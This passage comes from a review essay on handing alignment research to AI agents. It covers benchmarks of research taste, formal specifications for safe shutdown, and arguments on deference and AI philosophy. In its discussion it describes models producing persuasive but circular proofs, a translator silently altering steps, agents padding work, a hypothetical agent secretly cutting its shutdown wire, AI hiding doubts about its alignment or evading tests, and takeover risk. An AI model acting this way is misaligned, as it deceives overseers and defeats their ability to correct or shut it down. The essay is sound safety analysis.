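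The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true. The model has to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it can't do well by contradicting everything. This method closed 82% of the gap. The refinement is sensible, but the main idea was already known.

### Does it help to start in different places?

The two studies seem to conflict on how much variety matters. In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent was given a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using the student's internal activity or giving some examples more weight. Agents in the other team chose their own directions and soon settled on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score, though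 the second still scored nearly three times the human baseline.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. As the agents worked, the variety of their methods stayed level or fell slightly while their scores kept rising. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers also tested starting directions on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. In some teams, each of the five agents started with a different human idea. In others, all five started with the same idea or with none.

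Chen and colleagues measured the variety of methods by entropy, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equally popular approaches. Teams with five different ideas started at the equivalent of about 3.7 approaches, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later in the runs all the teams fell to about 1.3. The teams with no human ideas had the highest final scores, but the scores were too close to show a real difference between teams.

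Neither study tested why the results differ, so any explanation is an inference. The difference could be chance, since Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, while Chen and colleagues ran seven of each kind in the jailbreak test. The agents in August may also have started with better default ideas. They had a survey of published methods to read, and for a familiar failure such as sycophancy, the most popular published approach works fairly well. When the agents' first ideas are good, they lose little by all starting with the same one. In April, the approaches that the undirected agents converged on seem to have been worse, so making some agents start elsewhere helped.

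The August agents could also see a leaderboard and copy the leader's code, which would tend to lead them to similar approaches wherever they started. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the April agents also shared their code and findings.

If the quality of the default idea matters most, variety should be most valuable for construction problems, where people have already tried the obvious approaches and found that they don't work. But asking for unusual ideas may not be enough. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which agents could test a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently surprising. On the benchmarks, the winning methods did at least as well as those from ordinary searches. In the audit, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was hardly better than no training.

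The human ideas weren't clearly more novel either. For these two failures, the judges rated their novelty at 36 and 41 out of 100, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners at 39 and 42.

### Choosing which experiment to run

An agent may do well because it chooses good experiments or because it writes code quickly and runs many experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated these abilities by letting the tested model only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks came from AI research generally and included choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

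They measured how much computation the model and the expert each needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours on a chip to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

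The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which don't account for speed, have doubled only about every 15 months. The models' speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the AI-proposed solutions. A solution could tune a known recipe, combine published components, modify a published component, or contain an invented one. None of the 540 contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent any components either. Of their solutions, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned recipes and 8% were modifications.

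This definition of invention is demanding, and even RSA might not have met it. The absence of inventions therefore doesn't prove that the models found no rare ideas. Stronger evidence is that experts could produce the same kinds of solution within the same 40 hours of computation.

The April study, the August study and TasteVal all show measured improvement, but none clearly shows an AI system finding a rare idea. The most likely exception is the method that recovered 0.97 of the gap in April, since the best published method that the researchers tuned had recovered less than half of it. But much simpler methods had already recovered two-thirds. In all three cases, the agents could try something, see a numerical result and try again, and they used that feedback very well.

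The AI agents were less good at deciding whether a result was real. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In TasteVal this mostly wastes computation, because an independent test at the end shows how good the solution is. In a safety assessment there may never be such a test, so a lucky result could remain among the evidence.

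Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks. They told the models that their work would be scored but not how, and gave them no scores along the way. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts used for comparison had also seen their own scores, and might have done worse without them.

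Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, but its results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

### Work that has no score

Many theorists work on problems that don't have even a hidden score. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) reports that, as of February 2025, he found AI useful for such research only as a sounding board. When he asked a model to solve a technical problem, it would give a plausible-looking proof that assumed, in one of its steps, what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and proofs from OpenAI's o1 fooled him for longer. He concluded that the models strongly favored being convincing over being correct.

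A colleague predicted that Demski would soon need a team of mathematicians to find the mistakes in a model's proofs. Demski disagreed, because he could always ask for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model couldn't write one. Models can now write such proofs for some very hard theorems, so his complaint about proofs is largely out of date for exactly stated theorems. But he also wrote that nobody had a good formal account of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety, and a proof assistant can't provide one.

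*What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2026, was about using AI in the mathematical study of agents, which includes the work on logical induction and corrigibility. One participant wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "mediocre taste". They found it good at quickly running simple empirical tests, but otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". This is one person's experience, and it predates the model that beat the experts in TasteVal.

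Two benchmarks from August 2026 give more systematic evidence. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It used 92 pairs where the researchers had given the two proposals clearly different scores and felt confident about them after discussion. Baig et al. estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been doing little better than guessing.

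Claude Opus 5 also scored close to chance, although it had roughly matched the best experts on four TasteVal tasks when it could see its scores. A plausible reason is that in TasteVal it could run an experiment and revise its judgment, whereas in TASTE it had to judge an idea from a description. However, TASTE's answer key consists of researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The models' low scores therefore show that their judgments differed from the experts', but not necessarily that those judgments were wrong.

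Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments can't readily settle. In the most heavily weighted test, models rate objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and the researchers compare these ratings with experts' ratings. The other two test whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and whether it can work through difficult problems in decision theory.

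Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and the practical maximum is about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. On the decision-theory questions, which have definite answers, Fable 5 got 98% right. The ratings of arguments are less certain, because they are opinions and only some of the arguments had more than one rater. But when several people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

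A theorist could use this ability to tell which objections to a draft definition are serious. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a better definition.

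## What the sorting implies for handing alignment research to AI

A laboratory that wants to solve the shutdown problem has to decide what safe shutdown means, find a design that provides it, prove that the design works, and test it in real models. AI could help with each step, but how much of a step the laboratory can safely delegate depends on how rare working answers are and how reliably anyone can recognise one.

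### A rare idea with a weak check

Nobody has written a definition of safe shutdown that most researchers accept. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether an agent may cause its own shutdown. Thorstad's definition also differs in covering any request to shut down and in requiring obedience only in specified circumstances. Soares and colleagues earlier wanted agents to repair a broken shutdown button, a requirement that both later definitions omit.

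AI can draft thousands of definitions for people to judge. If one draft in a thousand is right and reviewers accept 5% of the wrong ones, only about 2% of the accepted drafts are right. This plan fails if researchers adopt a persuasive definition with a subtle flaw and spend years building on it.

AI may be more useful here as a critic. If it can describe an agent that satisfies a draft and still does something terrible, people can usually confirm the flaw at once. They still have to decide how to fix it and when to stop looking for other flaws.

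### A rare idea with a strict check

Once researchers have settled on a definition and written it in a proof assistant, they can leave much of the search for a design to AI, as Alpöge did with the Riemann proof. But they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the proof assistant would not catch a mistake there.

Suppose they write two of the requirements like this:

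1. If the button's signal reaches the agent, the agent shuts down at the next step.
2. Nothing the agent does changes how likely a person is to push the button.

An agent that secretly cuts the wire from the button meets both requirements. People are as likely to push the button as before, and the agent never has to shut down because the signal never arrives. One requirement concerns the button push and the other concerns the signal, but neither covers the wire that connects them. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that this agent meets the requirements.

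A large search makes such loopholes more dangerous. If one design in a million does what people want and one in ten thousand passes by exploiting a loophole, 99% of the designs that pass will be ones people don't want. The checker never accepts a false proof, but it still accepts one in ten thousand of the designs that don't do what people want.

Slips of logic can do the same harm. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a highest value. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third requires only that for every point there is a point at least as high, which is trivially true because the two can be the same point. Current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three. A similar slip could turn "one design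 obeys in every situation" into "for every situation, some design obeys", which is much easier to prove and nearly useless.

People make these mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited formal specifications for programming tasks and found 21 that misstated the task described in English. In another kind of error, Lean grouped "and" and "implies" differently than the writer intended, so the condition ruled nothing out.

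Having AI do the translation can hide mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student's step would not compile, for instance because it multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. The system repaired such steps without flagging the change, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A researcher who asks an AI to translate a muddled requirement might likewise get back a clear one that means something else.

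*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that software engineers have known about this problem for years. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, needed many rounds of revision before its formal specification matched the behaviour it wanted. AI can speed up these revisions. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), an agent that gets stuck on a proof looks for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the statement goes back for review. Researchers working on shutdown could ask an AI for the worst agent that meets their requirements, fix the gap it reveals, and ask again. If the AI eventually finds no more bad agents, that is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found one if one existed.

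A theorem's assumptions need the same scrutiny. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem about a shutdown-seeking AI whose shutdown button is outside the box that confines it, so an escape gives people a warning. The proof is a few lines long, but it assumes that capabilities don't jump too far at once, that the AI really has the goal of being shut down, and that people stop building stronger systems after the warning. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it couldn't confirm that a company would stop building stronger systems.

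### Routine work, with and without a strict check

Much of the remaining work on shutdown is routine and easy to check, such as translating an accepted proof into Lean or writing the code for a grid world. AI can do nearly all of it, and people mainly have to protect the checker. In one experiment reported in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), agents spent about 150 rounds renaming and repackaging a single unproved hypothesis while the file grew to thousands of lines. The paper recommends that people approve the target statements before work begins and that a separate system, out of the agents' reach, check every claim of success. With these precautions, failures mostly waste time and computation.

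Testing real models is also fairly routine, but it is much harder to check. Nayebi says that proving a design corrigible moves the remaining risk into "data coverage and evaluation quality". AI can write shutdown scenarios, run them and draft the report. People still have to decide which results count as evidence, look for assumptions that several results share, and investigate some cases closely. The plan fails if the report is wrong and nobody notices, and Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of misleading safety assessment.

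Using more agents could make this worse. Pfau argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because each scientist has excellent judgement. If a few similar models do most of a field's work, that safeguard disappears.

### Using checkable work to judge the rest

Carlsmith would start with the work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He wants to reach an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since the superintelligence would itself qualify, and he thinks it is probably much easier.

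He would then have automated researchers run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge conceptual work. Some would test ways of examining the work itself, such as debate. Others would study the AI that produced it, by looking at its internal workings or at how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. People already judge a colleague's paper in both ways. They read it, but they also trust it partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right.

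For the shutdown problem, researchers could plant gaps like the cut wire in draft definitions and measure whether AI critics help reviewers find them. This should produce better critics, though planted errors have their usual limits.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't need major conceptual advances that can't be tested. If he is wrong, his plan needs help with conceptual work before anyone can reliably judge that help. He also says a shortage of good training examples, effort or time could make the plan fail, and admits he has no clever answer to this.

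Some theorists are trying to bring more of the field within reach of formal checks. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and others founded the organisation they describe in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes its aim of finding "principled reasons" to be confident that alignment carries over to situations people can't control. The founders hope automated research will let theory advance fast enough.

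### Training AI to seek the truth

Yudkowsky and Wentworth have both worried that if people train AI to do research they don't understand, it will repeat their mistakes more convincingly. Josh Clymer answers them in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He argues that graders don't need to know the right conclusion as long as they can tell whether an agent is improving its beliefs sensibly. He compares graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide the stone without carrying it to the target.

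In practice, developers would score agents on how they respond to evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. They would choose questions the graders have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. They would train several agents in slightly different ways, so that the agents could research and debate hard questions, such as whether to deploy a model, before giving a joint answer.

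Clymer would test the method by withholding everything written after a date such as 2020 and asking the agents to make forecasts and rediscover important results. This is a much better check than asking whether people like the answers. However, it can include only discoveries that people eventually made and recognised, so an agent that passed might still be poor at finding a definition that nobody has found.

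One critic replied that AI's bad work is often subtly bad, so finding the mistakes takes longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can identify them. That qualification is a large concession, because the worry is about mistakes that graders miss. His stronger argument is that agents only have to reach better conclusions than people would have reached on their own. He also grants that the method fails if agents actually want approval rather than truth, since they would appear to seek the truth as long as people could check.

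### When to defer

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers the conditions under which people could stop checking AI's work. By deferring, he means letting AI do virtually all the work of developing its successors, handling outside risks such as reckless competitors, and making strategic decisions. The AI must not be scheming and must accept correction. It must also do good work on problems where nobody can check the results, and keep doing so through the equivalent of years or decades of human work.

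The AI doesn't have to be perfect at first. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation makes the next one wiser and better aligned. Success depends on how well these systems find flaws in one another. Suppose an AI has ten subtle flaws in its judgement and each new generation adds two. If each generation removes half of the flaws it inherits, the number falls towards four, but if it removes only a tenth, the number rises towards twenty.

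Greenblatt suggests aiming for AI judgement as good as that of top human experts, even though those experts disagree widely. He would hand alignment research to systems only slightly more capable than necessary. Such systems might already work over 30 times as fast as people, and smarter ones would probably be harder to align. If the systems start well, he thinks they would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over competitors.

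Getting that good start is the hard part, because a laboratory would have to infer from tests how AI will behave on work that people can't check, at a scale it can't risk trying even once. Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if there are only a few months to do it, and says deferring to AI in a rush carries huge risks.

His conditions include competence as well as good intentions. Better intentions wouldn't have helped whoever wrote the requirements that overlooked the wire. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks a lack of competence may be the greater danger. If an AI isn't trying, people will notice on easy tasks, but an AI could try hard and still, in Dai's words, "only generate solutions that look good to humans and themselves". *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports Wentworth's related view that bad work that looks good is more likely to lead to disaster than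 scheming is. Neither estimates how likely this is.

### What becomes scarce

If AI gets very good at finding ideas, people will spend more of their time on specifying problems and recognising solutions. Suppose a problem takes two months to specify and nine months to solve, and the solution takes one month to confirm. An AI that solves the problem 100 times faster cuts the total from twelve months to just over three. Solving it 1,000 times faster saves only two or three more days.

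In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does its share of the work instantly, it must do 80% of the work to make research five times faster and 90% to make it ten times faster. One commenter on Clymer's post thinks that AIs without interesting ideas could make safety research five to ten times faster just by doing week-long machine-learning tasks. Another replies that solving alignment takes a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that week-long machine-learning tasks probably don't make up 90% of the work.

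A design for safe shutdown could be very valuable even if nobody could follow its proof, as long as people could read its requirements and assumptions and run the design. But an unreadable set of requirements would have very little value, because nobody could check it for gaps.

Even without a usable design, unreadable proofs could show what is possible. The five shutdown requirements can be combined in 31 ways. Using one fixed formal version of the requirements, AI could try to prove for each combination either that some design meets it or that none can. Even if nobody understood the proofs, people could read the list of results in a minute and decide which requirement to give up. But they wouldn't learn why the requirements conflict, so they might not think of a better requirement.

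An unreadable argument in prose has no such value of its own. If an AI writes a safety assessment that nobody can follow, the conclusion is only as credible as the AI. Carlsmith thinks people don't have to understand how to build a safe superintelligence, because they don't have to build it themselves. That may be right, but then they need good reasons to trust whoever does understand.

### Which problems benefit first

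AI should speed up research first where a program can score the results, as one did for Anthropic's automated researchers. Within alignment, that favours construction problems with exact requirements. But much of the research that makes AI more capable also has good metrics. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how easily AI could speed them up. Its author expects capabilities research to speed up first, mainly because its feedback is clearer. Ruling out scheming wouldn't change that conclusion.

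Some critics fear that this gap is permanent. A company can ultimately judge capabilities by its revenue, whereas people may have only their own fallible judgement to rely on when deciding whether an AI is aligned. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment would close the gap, and people would have to slow capabilities research.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because companies also want AI to do commercial work that is hard to judge, such as business strategy, and will spend heavily on learning to evaluate it. He adds that the solutions might come too late for alignment. The critics haven't shown that the gap must be permanent, but even a temporary gap could be a serious problem.

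Suppose a careful safety assessment takes four months and a new model arrives every six months. If AI research shortens the time between models to two months, the laboratory has to delay models, assess several at once, or assess them less carefully. Faster progress on construction problems could help if it produced, for example, a reliable way to elicit what a model knows. But the laboratory would have to wait for that method and learn to use it properly.

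*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would stop making its AI more capable once the AI could do all the necessary safety research, then spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy enough to take over the work. Making the AI even smarter wouldn't speed up the research much, because people would have to understand each result before relying on it. But if AI is unusually bad at conceptual work, it will be extremely good at speeding up AI development by the time it can do all the safety research. Even under this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome".

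Greenblatt therefore wants developers to improve models' conceptual skills early, so that they can hand alignment research to less capable systems, which are less likely to scheme. He expects companies to neglect these skills because tasks with quick feedback bring more obvious commercial gains. His proposal also carries a risk, since better conceptual reasoning could help a model think about its own goals and how to get past its tests. But if developers wait for the skills to emerge, they may have to trust a system that is far more capable in every other way.

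### AI that is good at philosophy

Philosophy has no score to improve and no proof assistant to settle disputes, but Carlsmith explains in a later essay why alignment may need it. Philosophers work out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and AI will constantly meet unfamiliar cases. There may be no objectively right way to extend a concept, so AI might have to learn specifically human ways of doing it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do this, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to.

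He thinks many philosophical questions can wait, and that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people. Manipulation is more urgent, because even the AI systems that help with alignment research may be able to influence people in ways those people can't recognise. These systems would need a good sense of what counts as manipulation from the start.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to train AI for such questions. The essay gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. In the "escalating ladder" method, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. But if each generation has a 95% chance of judging its successors correctly, the chance that ten generations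 all judge correctly is only about 60%.

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train AI systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition, and see which do best in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then ask the best performers philosophical questions. But two systems might forecast elections equally well and disagree completely about ethics, much as the honest and dishonest reporters in the vault example gave the same answers in training. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting the systems' answers where they agree, but systems trained on the same human writing could make the same mistake.

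Building an AI that is competent at alignment research might create a new problem. In December 2025, Dai argued in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that a good alignment researcher has to understand what values are. Philosophers haven't settled this, so a competent researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain. Some plausible answers, such as that morality is objective, would sometimes require an AI to go against human wishes. An AI that takes these answers seriously can't be sure that it ought to stay aligned with people.

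Dai concludes that alignment training may suppress or distort philosophical reasoning. An AI might become convinced that there is no objective morality, because that belief is the easiest to reconcile with obedience. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might doubt that it should be aligned and hide that doubt.

The argument is weakest where it infers disloyalty from uncertainty. A person who isn't sure whether morality is objective can still keep promises, and an AI that doubts its own values has a good reason to let people correct them. But that reason gets weaker as the AI becomes a better judge than the people correcting it, a difficulty Dai also raises for corrigible agents. Researchers could check whether alignment training distorts a model's views on ethics by comparing them before and after training, but a difference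 wouldn't show which views were better.

Others want AI to act on its own moral conclusions. A Forethought essay argues that if people hand over important decisions, they should choose AI that reflects carefully and does what it thinks best, even where this departs from current practice. Otherwise, the essay warns, AI might lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today. This approach would avoid the conflict Dai describes by giving up some human control, and it depends heavily on the AI's philosophy being good. One *AI 2040* writer, who also favours letting AI solve such problems, agrees that making it competent enough "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

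A commenter on Dai's argument proposes dividing the work among AI systems. One would do philosophical research without applying the conclusions to itself, and others would use its findings on behalf of people or simply follow instructions. This could remove much of the conflict, though people would still have to judge whether the research was good.
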